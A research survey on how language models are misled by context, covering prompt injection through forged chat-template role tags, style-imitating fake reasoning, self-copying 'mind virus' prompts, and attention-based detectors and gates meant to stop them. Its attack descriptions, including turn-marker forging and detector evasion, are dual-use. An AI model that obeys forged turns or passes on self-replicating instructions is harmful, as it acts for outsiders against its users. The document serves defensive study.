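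Researchers chose science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user named a wrong answer. To find the attention heads responsible, they patched head outputs from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it. The opinion began to affect the last token around layer 12, but the model's answer formed only from layer 17 on. A few heads before layer 17 carried the opinion. Restoring the outputs of the top four cut agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5% of these questions. Setting just one of these heads to zero raised accuracy by up to 44% when the user gave a wrong opinion, and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 6%.

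None of the ten strongest opinion heads is an induction head by the study's test, which requires a score in the top 5% on both prefix matching and copying. By itself this is weak evidence, because only seven of the model's 1,024 heads pass, so ten heads picked at random would all fail about 93% of the time. The copying scores of all ten opinion heads were near zero, which is stronger evidence.

Chen and colleagues also had the user describe the wrong answer without using any of its words, such as calling hydrogen the lightest element. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before, so those eight can't depend on copying a shared word. When the researchers moved a head's output into an unrelated question, it did little to promote the original wrong answer. The heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer, and later heads use that pointer to find the answer in the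 prompt.

False induction heads, in contrast, appear in late layers and directly promote the wrong label. A false statement in the context can apparently affect the output through more than one path, even when the resulting error looks the same. When the user expressed doubt without naming an alternative, yet another, largely different set of heads mattered. Chen and colleagues studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether larger models work the same way.

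### Removing heads from newer models

Halawi and colleagues tested GPT-J, which was already old at the time. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) is the closest repetition on newer models. In its main task, a model had to work out from examples which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for, but one example used the wrong operation. Across this task and another with invented words, the single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when seven of the eight examples were correct. Of the Qwen3 4B answers that the bad example changed from right to wrong, 81% followed the bad example's operation.

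Jiao and colleagues looked for two kinds of head. Vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to one example and change their output a lot when that example is corrupted. Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, shift their support from the correct operation to the wrong one. The researchers ablated 5, 8 or 10 heads of either kind. At best, this improved accuracy on corrupted prompts by a relative 11.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, 10.3% for Qwen3 0.6B, 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.9% for Qwen3 4B. Ablating random heads made every model slightly worse.

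These gains are small. A relative improvement of 4.6% would take a model from 60% to about 63%, and each figure is the best of six attempts. In both families the larger model benefited less, though two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend. The figures also don't measure the ablation's effect on prompts without errors, which a defender would need to know.

Removing ordinary induction heads may be even riskier. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports that ablating three of them could improve performance on simple pattern tasks, but that Llama 3.1 8B broke down easily under the same ablation.

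All of these ablations were experiments to find out what the heads do. None of the studies tested head removal against a deliberate attack such as ICLAttack or BadChain, or on a frontier model, whose weights only its developer can change.

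## Prompt injection with imitated chat templates

An AI agent is a model that can call tools such as a web browser or a calendar. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads, and the agent carries them out as if its user had asked. Many current models ignore most planted instructions written as plain text, but follow them far more often when the text imitates the chat format that marks who is speaking.

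### How a template turns speakers into tokens

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with some text and a role (system, user, assistant or tool). A chat template turns that list into one sequence of tokens. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the format used by Alibaba's Qwen models. Each turn starts with a special token, followed by the name of the role, the message and another special token that closes the turn. Other markers enclose tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning.

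Let $b$ and $e$ be the markers that begin and end a turn. The template writes a message $m$ from role $r$ as

$$T(r,m)=b\;r\;m\;e .$$

Suppose a user asks an agent when a café opens, and the agent fetches the café's web page. Apart from the tool call, the context then holds the user's question, the page as a tool result, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The most probable continuation is a sentence giving the opening hours.

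Now suppose someone has edited the page. After the opening hours $d$, it contains an end marker, a begin marker, the word "user" and a harmless request $x$ to set a reminder to water the plants. The template wraps this page like any other:

$$T(\text{tool},\;d\,e\,b\,\text{user}\,x)=b\,\text{tool}\,d\,e\;\;b\,\text{user}\,x\,e=T(\text{tool},d)\;T(\text{user},x).$$

The model would have received this same sequence if the page had contained only the opening hours and the user had then asked for a reminder. Chat training makes models likely to act on the newest user message, so the model writes a call to the calendar tool. If the agent's software runs the call without further checks, the reminder appears in the calendar.

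If the host's software converts the markers on the page into real marker tokens, a context with an imitated turn is identical to one with a real turn, and no training could teach a model to tell them apart. The host can avoid this by splitting the imitated markers into ordinary tokens that spell them out. The contexts then differ, so a model could learn to treat the imitation as part of the page, but it might not.

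### ChatInject

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much the imitation adds. They tested four kinds of planted text:

- an instruction in plain text, after a demand to ignore all earlier instructions
- the same words with forged role tags, which present the demand as a system message and the instruction as a user message
- an invented seven-turn conversation, in plain text, in which a user and an assistant come to agree that the action is needed
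- the same conversation with forged role tags

GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, and the researchers checked them by hand. The tests came from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks of simulated agent tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out every step of the planted task. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on six open-weight models, each attacked with its own chat template.

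| Model | Instruction, plain | Instruction, forged tags | Conversation, plain | Conversation, forged tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 17.5 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 80.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3 | 51.4 | 3.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 48.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 24.7 |
| Average, AgentDojo (all rows above) | 5.2 | 32.1 | 20.0 | 39.0 |
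| Average, InjecAgent | 15.1 | 45.9 | 7.7 | 52.3 |

Adding forged chat template tags to an instruction, without changing its wording, raised the average attack success rate by 27 percentage points on AgentDojo and 31 on InjecAgent. With the tags in place, replacing the instruction with a persuasive conversation added only another 6 or 7 points.

Averaged over InjecAgent and AgentDojo, tags added about 3 points more to a conversation than to a single instruction. This is small next to the differences between models, although Chang and colleagues describe the synergy between tags and conversation as strong. On InjecAgent, the tags added 45 points to a conversation and 31 to a single instruction, while on AgentDojo they added 19 to a conversation and 27 to a single instruction.

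The forged turns also made Qwen3 less likely to complete the user's own request. It completed 80.7% of its AgentDojo tasks without an attack, 50.9% with a plain planted instruction, and 28.3% with forged tags. Llama 4 completed only 22.8% of tasks even without an attack, so its low attack rates on AgentDojo may partly reflect difficulty completing any task, including the attacker's. On InjecAgent, 79.4% of forged-tag attacks on Llama 4 succeeded.

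An attacker can also imitate parts of the template other than the speaker labels. For the five models that have tool-call markers, adding a forged fragment of a tool call raised the average by another 7 points on InjecAgent and 9 on AgentDojo.

### Borrowed templates and closed models

Companies rarely publish the templates of closed models, so an attacker has to guess. Chang and colleagues tried the templates of seven open model families on GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AgentDojo, the best template for each closed model came from the same company's open models. OpenAI's open template raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's raised it on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%, but Google's raised it on Gemini only from 8.2% to 10.3%. On InjecAgent, a different company's template worked best on all three models, so choosing a template from the same company is less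 reliable than the AgentDojo results suggest.

Some open models responded almost only to their own markers. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed 57.2% of instructions in its own template and at most 0.3% in any other. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 14.1% and 0.5%. The researchers accessed all the models through commercial providers and don't say whether the providers' software turned forged markers into real marker tokens. If only some providers' software did, that may explain part of the difference between models.

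Later attacks on closed models succeeded much more often. Deng and colleagues reported that an automated version of template injection had an average success rate of 79.76% on AgentDojo across seven closed-source agents, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3. They also assessed 942 commercial agents and found more than 70 vulnerabilities, all of which the vendors confirmed.

Forged turns remain a weak point in newer models. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google safety report in which an attacker with 150 attempts per scenario broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios, while an attacker restricted to injecting forged turns broke it in 64%. An automated search can evidently miss this method and end up with weaker ones.

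### Sounding like the user

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how a model internally represents the speaker of a passage. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five sets of role tags and trained a linear classifier, which they call a role probe, to predict the tags from the model's activations. Because the passages were the same in every class, the probe could learn only the differences in activations that the tags caused.

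They then applied the probe to real conversations in four open models. When they put user text inside tool tags, the probe still assigned it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and at most 20% of being tool output. In a conversation about gardening, passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% inside user tags. The probe was trained only on tags but responded to style, which suggests that the model represents tags and style in much the same way.

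Ye and colleagues tested an attack that places invented reasoning, written in the target model's own style, inside a user message or web page. Across six OpenAI models, the attack raised compliance with a set of harmful requests from at most 4% to between 17% and more than 80%. Silly justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), but rewording the same argument in a different style cut success from 61% to 10%.

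One experiment on ordinary prompt injection used 212 framings around a fixed command to upload a private file. Some framings stated that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probe gave the command its lowest user scores and 70% of the time when it gave the highest. The score still partly predicted obedience among framings that claimed the same role.

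The researchers conclude that role boundaries don't exist inside the model and that style overrides tags. The ChatInject results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this claim. Adding forged tags to the same words took gpt-oss-120b, one of the four models in the probe study, from 0.3% to 51.4% on AgentDojo, so tags clearly still affect the model. Both studies fit a more modest reading, in which the model combines every available cue about who is speaking, including tags, style and explicit claims, and an attacker can forge all of them.

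The evidence that role confusion causes obedience is also incomplete. A framing that makes a command look more like user text may also make it more persuasive in other ways, and the researchers did not change the model's activations directly to separate these effects. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) later trained similar probes on newer Qwen and Gemma models and measured how strongly untrusted text registered as a system message. In two comparisons, the probes scored 0.82 and 0.63 on Qwen, and 0.80 and 0.76 on Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. These results are useful but far from decisive. The test also used user messages rather than tool results, so it doesn't directly repeat the original.

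### "Banana" and "orange" as speakers

A model can learn substitute role tags from repetition. When Anil and colleagues replaced a chat's role tags with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant, the model soon represented each word like the tag it replaced. If the assistant spoke first, the model initially swapped the two roles, presumably because a user normally speaks first, but it corrected this as the conversation continued.

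An induction head could supply that correction. At a new "banana", it could find the earlier ones and retrieve information about the text that followed them, which always looked like a user's message. But the speakers also took turns, so the model could have predicted the next speaker from the previous message alone. Anil and colleagues measured correlations and did not ablate any heads. A conversation in which one speaker sometimes sends two messages in a row would help separate these explanations, and ablating induction heads during the first few exchanges would directly test whether they supply the correction.

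The experiment also differs from a prompt injection because the substitute tags were the only tags in those conversations, whereas a forged conversation in a web page sits inside a real tool result, with real tags before and after it. A model that can learn new tags may therefore not accept them inside a tool result. Seven turns labelled with plain role names succeeded against GLM-4.5 only 0.1% of the time on InjecAgent, but 17.5% of the time on AgentDojo.

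### What a tag filter can and can't remove

The obvious defence is to delete the official markers from anything a tool returns, much as hosts can strip role tags from user messages to hinder many-shot jailbreaks. The ChatInject results suggest this is worth doing. A perfect filter would reduce an attack with forged tags to roughly its plain-text equivalent. On AgentDojo, that would lower the average attack success rate from 32.1% to 5.2% for a single instruction, but only from 39.0% to 20.0% for a conversation. Qwen3 would still follow the conversation 60.9% of the time.

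Attackers can also disguise the markers. Chang and colleagues randomly changed a tenth of the characters in each template by deleting, replacing or adding characters. The altered versions still beat the plain-text attacks on all three models they tested. As described, however, the test didn't include a filter. If each character had a one in ten chance of changing, about 35% of ten-character markers would be unchanged, and a filter would still catch those. The result shows that an attack can still work when some of its markers are damaged, but not how well it works when every official marker is gone.

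Disguising the markers more heavily defeats the attack. When the researchers spelled them with lookalike characters from other alphabets, the success rate on Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b fell to exactly the plain-text rate, and on Llama 4 it fell from 17.2% to 1.5%. The altered markers may look the same to a person, but they produce different tokens. A filter therefore has to cover only the variants that still work on the model. There are fewer of these than a person would recognise, but many more than the official markers, because they include other companies' templates and the lightly damaged versions.

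Filters of this kind don't catch imitated style. Invented reasoning needs no markers, and neither does a sentence stating that the following text comes from the user. The banana and orange experiment also shows that, given enough turns, a model can learn labels that no filter would list.

ChatInject also tested putting tool results between delimiters, warning the model in advance, and repeating the user's request afterwards. With any of these defences, template attacks still succeeded more often than plain injections did with no defence. Two detectors did lower attack success, but they discarded the entire tool result whenever they flagged it, so the agent often couldn't finish its task. The detectors caught conversations with forged tags more often than plain ones, so the tags make an attack easier to detect as well as more effective.

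### What repetition adds

These results depend little on repetition. The forged-tag instruction has one system message and one user message, and Ye and colleagues' attacks fit in a single message or page. When Chang and colleagues varied the number of turns in their conversations, attack success stayed about the same, although the agent completed fewer of the user's tasks as the conversations got longer. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, the success rate on Claude 2.0 rose from near zero to more than half as examples were added.

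The content of the conversation mattered more than its length. Appeals to urgency and threats of social disapproval generally worked better than negotiation. These conversations build up to one request without repeating examples of obedience, so their success shows that an attacker doesn't need to fill a web page with dozens of forged examples, though that attack might also work.

Successful injections can be short. In tests on Qwen3.6-35B, the median successful injection from Damianakis and Psounis' method was 31 words long, while the medians for three other automated attackers ranged from 70 to 219 words. None of the four attackers succeeded in more than 6.2% of scenarios on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

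### Prompts that get themselves copied

Some planted text does include instructions to repeat it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to write messages that persuade an agent to save them and pass them on to the next agent. The search repeatedly arrived at instructions to copy the text word for word, because messages that agents paraphrased lost their content after a few steps. When an agent saved the message in the file that becomes part of its system prompt, the next agent adopted it 55% of the time, compared with 17% for other files, mostly because agents with the message in an ordinary file never tried to pass it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the messages tested. Even when one was planted in its standing instructions, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. More capable models were not always more resistant, since GPT-5.4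 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in the system prompt protected agents almost completely, and the search failed to find messages that spread through a simulated social network.

These experiments measured behaviour, and nobody appears to have tied this kind of copying to induction heads or any other circuit. An induction head could plausibly help an agent reproduce a long message accurately once it has begun, but Sonnet 4.6 can copy text too. The difference between models and settings was whether the agent agreed to pass the message on, and a warning changed that with the weights unchanged.

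## Defences that read or change attention under prompt injection

Attention is the only route by which an injected instruction in a web page can affect an agent's next token. Some defences therefore measure how much attention the model gives to untrusted text and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Others limit how much attention the model can give that text. Both kinds need access to the model's internals and a record of which tokens came from the user and which from a tool, so only whoever runs the model can use them.

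### The distraction effect

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) examined attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its answer. With ordinary data, some heads in the early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B attended strongly to the instruction. When the data contained an injection, those heads shifted attention from the instruction towards the injection, which the paper calls the distraction effect. Types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the instruction.

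For head $h$ in layer $l$, their score is the total attention from the last token to the instruction $I$:

$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)=\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^{l,h}.$$

Most heads don't show the effect clearly. To find those that do, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, gave the model an instruction to say a certain word, and made an attacked copy of each sentence by appending a command to say something else. They kept a head only if

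$$\mu_N-k\sigma_N>\mu_A+k\sigma_A,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score on normal ($N$) and attacked ($A$) inputs, and $k$ is 4. This is a strict test. If both standard deviations are 0.05, the means have to differ by more than 0.4. In Llama 3 8B, 0.3% of heads passed, or about three out of 1,024. The detector averages the scores of the selected heads and flags a prompt when this "focus score" falls below a threshold.

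AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on one benchmark and at least 0.97 on another. Prompt-Guard, a detector that Meta had trained on many known injections, scored 0.97 and 0.75. Averaging over every attention head in Llama 3, instead of only the selected ones, lowered Attention Tracker's score on the second benchmark from 0.986 to 0.821.

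### Longer inputs, different heads

These were mostly short prompts with crude injections. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) ran the detector with the same models on AgentDojo, where the injection is inside a long tool result. The average AUROC was 0.57, barely better than guessing. In Llama 3 8B, the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped.

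Length may be part of the reason, but the heads also behaved differently. In Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of their attention when the tool result contained an attack. Attention Tracker discards these heads because its rule counts only drops in attention. Kawasaki and Lee replaced the rule with a classifier that uses every head and weights each by how well it separates attacks from harmless inputs, whether its attention rises or falls. Trained on AgentDojo examples, the classifier reached 0.94 on held-out ones, while Attention Tracker reached 0.62 with heads chosen from the same examples.

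These figures are rough, because the whole AgentDojo set had 51 samples. The classifier also loses the original method's main appeal, which was that heads chosen once on synthetic sentences would work everywhere. When trained on those sentences, it scored just 0.62 on AgentDojo. *AlignSentinel* (2026) also uses a trained classifier, and argues that averaging a few heads discards most of the information in the attention maps.

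Kawasaki and Lee also noticed that the published code for Attention Tracker computes a different score from the one in the paper. The code divides the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the data. The difference matters because of attention sinks. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on the first token (the sink), 30% on the instruction and 10% on the data. If the sink's share rises to 80% and the other two halve, the paper's score falls from 0.30 to 0.15, which looks like distraction. The code's score stays at 0.75. Later studies have mostly used the ratio, which seems the better choice.

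### Present or obeyed

A detector that rejects every page containing an injection stops the user's task unnecessarily when the model would have ignored the injection. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two linear classifiers on the attention ratios of all heads. One predicts whether the input contains an injection, and the other predicts whether the model will follow it.

The presence score detected injected instructions with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. But among attacked inputs, it predicted whether the model obeyed those instructions with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the classifier trained on obedience. The two relied on largely different attention heads. In Qwen3-8B, about 10 heads per task were enough to detect an injection, while the obedience classifier typically used between 100 and 300.

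In one of these tests, Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of a text under a strongly worded protective instruction. It followed none of the 500 injections, but Attention Tracker flagged all of them because attention had still shifted measurably. Even with the plainest instruction, the model didn't follow 322 of the 500. Qin and colleagues used both classifiers together and rejected 12.4% of those 322 inputs, while the successful attacks that got through made up 1.6% of all attempts.

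*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, by two researchers at the security company Operant AI, seems at first to contradict this. It compared five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B:

- Attention Tracker, using the ratio
- PIShield, a classifier trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones by the residual stream at the last prompt token
- an exposure probe, trained on agent runs to recognise that the latest tool result contained an injection
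- a role probe for system messages
- J-lens, which translates internal vectors into words, combined with a classifier that looks for concepts such as "injection" and "fraud"

Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. An OpenAI model judged that 800 of Qwen's responses and 569 of Gemma's obeyed the injection. The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the harmless prompts.

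| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting injections that worked and poor at detecting those that failed. PIShield showed the reverse pattern. The researchers suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore to reject, while a subtler one can influence the answer without the model recognising it as an attack. Even when a model recognises an injection, it may not resist it. They cite earlier work by Dong and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B explicitly noted the risk in 47% of 634 turns with a detected injection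 and still took no defensive action.

The two studies can be reconciled if a model must attend to an injection to obey it, but can attend to it without obeying. In the BASIS tests, which used a few standard attack formats on simple tasks, nearly every injection attracted attention. The Operant AI attacks were more varied, and many of those that failed apparently never attracted much attention. On this reading, the attention score measures a step between an injection being present and the model obeying it, and how well it predicts either one depends on the mix of attacks.

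The comparison may be flawed because it included attacks that succeeded only after the researchers added a directive to the end of the untrusted text. Text in that position might attract attention whether or not the model obeys it. These strengthened attacks made up 41% of the successes on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen. Since Attention Tracker's gap between obeyed and failed attacks was about 0.25 on both models, the added text probably didn't cause the gap.

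Attention Tracker no longer looks impressive as a general detector of prompt injection. Across all attacks, it scored 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, and a different signal did best on each model.

### Gates on attention

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, changed attention directly. In their method, the software running the model labels every token as trusted, untrusted or template. System prompts, user messages and the model's own output normally count as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and role markers as template. Each attention head then gets a small table of gates, one for each pairing of the attending token's label with the label of the token it attends to.

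If $s_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention score from position $i$ to position $j$, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their labels, the gated attention weight is

$$\tilde A_{ij}=\frac{\sigma(g_{c_i c_j})\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}\sigma(g_{c_i c_m})\,e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the learned number $g$ into a multiplier between 0 and 1. Suppose a head puts 45% of its attention on the user's request, 45% on an injected command and 10% on template tokens. With multipliers of 1, 0.1 and 0.9, the shares after renormalising become 77%, 8% and 15%. Another head in the same layer may keep its gate open, so the model can still read the page.

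Training adjusts only the gates and freezes the original weights. Each training prompt contains a user's instruction and an injected one, and training makes the model more likely to answer the user's instruction than the injected one. Llama-3.3-70B has 46,080 gate values to train, whereas SecAlign, a fine-tuning defence trained on the same kind of data, adjusts 349 million of the model's parameters.

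The host supplies the boundary between instructions and data, so the model doesn't have to infer it. A forged user turn inside a tool result stays untrusted, provided the software assigns labels by source and not by role markers in the text. But the gates depend on correct labels. They can't establish which websites deserve trust, and some tasks require an agent to follow outside instructions, for example to install a software package. Treating the model's own output as trusted may also be a weak point. If the model copies an injected command into its notes or reasoning, later positions can attend to the copy through open gates.

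### How far success falls

The table gives results, in percent, for Llama-3.3-70B on three agent-task benchmarks. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks.

| Benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Gates | SecAlign | Tasks completed, undefended | Gates | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 23.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 67.0 |
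| AgentDyn | 18.5 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 33.7 | 18.3 | 41.7 |
| WASP | 7.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 62.7 |

Adaptive attackers are a harder test. Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write injections against a chosen target. Its best version succeeded 99% of the time on undefended Llama, 82% with SecAlign and 1% with the gates. On gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 97%, 85% and 10%.

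The 10% success rate could be an underestimate. The attacker that achieved it had trained against SecAlign, while the one trained against the gates managed only 3%. That second attacker rarely succeeded during training, so it had little to learn from, and a more patient attacker might do better. An attacker with full access to the weights reached a 50% success rate against the gated gpt-oss-20b on two benchmarks, using roughly three times as much computation as it needed for the undefended model.

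### What the gates cost

On AgentDyn, the gated Llama completed little more than half as many tasks as the undefended model. The benchmark includes helpful instructions from outside sources, which a strict boundary would block. Such blocking can't fully explain the drop, though, because SecAlign also teaches the model to ignore instructions in data, yet it raised the completion rate.

The gates did much better than SecAlign on exam questions preceded by solved examples. With five examples, Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, was 56.3% with neither defence, 54.8% with the gates and 16.1% with SecAlign, which often made it answer one of the examples instead of the final question. This test marked the whole prompt as trusted, so the gates on untrusted text had no text to act on. It shows that ordinary few-shot prompts still work with the gates, but it did not test whether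 the model can still learn from examples in a retrieved document.

The defended model was also less likely to warn the user about attacks. When asked to summarise emails and point out injected instructions, gpt-oss-20b flagged 11.0% of the injections without the gates and 3.1% with them. Most gates reduce a head's attention to untrusted text, but a minority increase it. When Shilov and colleagues left only that minority active, the model flagged 28.2%, so those heads seem to help it notice attacks. All versions obeyed fewer than 1% of these injections.

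### Does attention cause the obedience?

High attention to a token doesn't prove that the token influenced the output, and attention sinks are a counterexample. Hung and colleagues observed that attention correlates with attack success, but they didn't test whether switching off the distracted heads makes injections fail.

The gates are better evidence because they change attention and leave the other weights unchanged. Shilov and colleagues also tried a version without training, in which every head of gpt-oss-20b gave untrusted tokens about a tenth of their usual attention weight relative to other tokens. On AgentDojo, 1.5% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 50.8% of its tasks while under attack. Learned gates did better on both measures, at 1.1% and 59.6%. With a stronger uniform cut, attack success fell below 0.4%, but the model completed only 22.6% of tasks.

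A model predictably fails to follow instructions in text it can barely attend to. The advantage of the learned gates is more informative because it shows that following a page's instructions and using its contents depend partly on different heads. It doesn't show that Attention Tracker selects the heads responsible for following the instructions. Testing that would require comparing its selection with the heads whose gates closed most tightly, which neither team appears to have done.

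In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) studied students who add injections to their answers to get better marks from an automatic grader. They compared three defensive instructions in Qwen3-4B, measuring how much attention each received and how much remained on the injection.

| Defensive instruction | Attention it received | Reduction in attention to the injection |
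|---|---|---|
| Boundary stated before the student's answer | 0.073 | 54.5% |
| Warning after the answer | 0.071 | about 28% |
| Final constraint on grading | about 0.090 | about 32% |

The instruction that received the most attention did not suppress the injection best. Li and colleagues conclude that competition for attention can't by itself explain why a defence works. They think the first instruction has an advantage because it can affect how the model represents the injected text, which an instruction placed after the injection can't do.

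That comparison is a good reason not to judge a defence by the attention it gets, but it is weak evidence against the gates. It covers one small model and averages over all heads, which could hide a few important ones. It measures protection by attention to the injection rather than by the marks awarded, so it doesn't show which instruction protected the grades. It also covers only injections that give explicit commands. The strongest attack in the study was a list of 32 invented grading examples, each with full marks, and nobody has shown how attention behaves in that case.

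Attackers can optimise their text to keep a detector's attention score normal. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used this method against Attention Tracker, which then missed 66% of attacks on one benchmark and all of them on another.

### Induction heads and real products

Nobody seems to have checked whether the distracted heads are induction heads. Hung and colleagues mention induction heads only as earlier work, and Shilov and colleagues cite research on copying heads as a reason to expect heads to specialise. Attention Tracker records where a head attends from one position. That doesn't show that the head does either prefix matching or copying, and Olsson and colleagues require both of an induction head.

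The last token of a prompt is usually part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. An induction head at that position would match earlier copies of the marker, and an ordinary injected sentence contains none. A forged conversation would contain several, so induction heads might attend to it even if they don't attend to plain injections. Running the repeated-random-token test on the three or so heads that Attention Tracker selects in Llama 3 8B would take very little time and would help show whether they are induction heads.

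No company is publicly known to use an attention-based detector or learned gates in a product. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) credits staff with work on an attention-based defence, but the defence it describes adding to Gemini 2.5 is training on examples of attacks. Shilov and colleagues have released their code and gated models.

These defences face two practical obstacles. Fast attention software never stores the full table of attention weights, and storing it raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a 2,048-token input in Kawasaki and Lee's tests. A detector needs only the last row of that table, so better software could remove most of this extra memory use. The gates have a more basic problem with models that replace some of their standard attention with linear variants, which need less computation but don't compute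 a separate weight for each pair of tokens. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for instance, has full attention in only one layer out of four.

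## Weakening or removing copying in the model itself

Detectors and gates control which text a model attends to, but they leave its ability to copy intact. Developers could instead weaken that ability, either by disabling parts of a trained model or by training a new one differently. The sink-neuron patch and the ablation of false induction heads each addressed one fault, but weakening copying in general would affect far more of what a model does.

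### Disabling heads and neurons after training

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* tested what Llama 3.1 8B loses when parts of its copying mechanism are disabled. The researchers ablated induction heads and also repetition neurons, which become more active when a model starts repeating itself. To find these neurons, they took 1,000 texts in which the model had started repeating itself and compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the 30 tokens after. Most of the neurons with the largest increase were in the late layers.

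The model then had to decide whether an input followed a pattern, given ten labelled examples in the prompt. The table shows the change in its accuracy, in percentage points. Every column except the last covers inputs that did follow the pattern.

| Pattern | 250 middle-layer neurons off | 250 late-layer neurons off | Top 3% of induction heads off | Same heads off, inputs without the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
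| Alternating letters (XHXH) | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 | +14.5 |
| One letter, then another three times (VDDD) | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 | +18.7 |
| Mirrored letters (XBVBX) | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 | +37.9 |
| A fruit, then an animal | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 | +3.2 |
| A vegetable, then a vehicle | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 | +18.3 |

Part of the collapse is a shift towards answering "no pattern". Half of the test inputs had no pattern, so overall accuracy fell by only 19 to 31 points when the induction heads were turned off, though that is still a heavy loss on tasks this simple. In one place the paper attributes the losses to three heads, and in another it attributes nearly the same losses to 3% of heads, or about 31. Its conclusion supports the larger number.

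Disabling the middle-layer neurons reduced loops in generated text while barely affecting pattern recognition. It also changed translation quality by less than one point of BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a reference translation, whereas disabling the late-layer neurons lowered the score by 4 to 12 points. The researchers recommend disabling the middle-layer neurons to stop unwanted loops. This looks unpromising as a defence against jailbreaks, because a model that still recognises patterns in its examples can presumably still pick up a pattern of compliance.

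### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, changed what the model learns from. Their method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, on the same 40 billion tokens. For the HAPAX model, they left out of the training loss every token that completes a repeated pair:

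$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $U$ contains only the positions $t$ at which the pair $(x_{t-1},x_t)$ has not appeared earlier in the context.

In the sentence "the cat sat while the cat slept", the second "cat" doesn't count towards the loss because "the cat" has already appeared, but "slept" still counts. The model still reads the excluded tokens as context. The rule excluded 31.7% of tokens across the training set.

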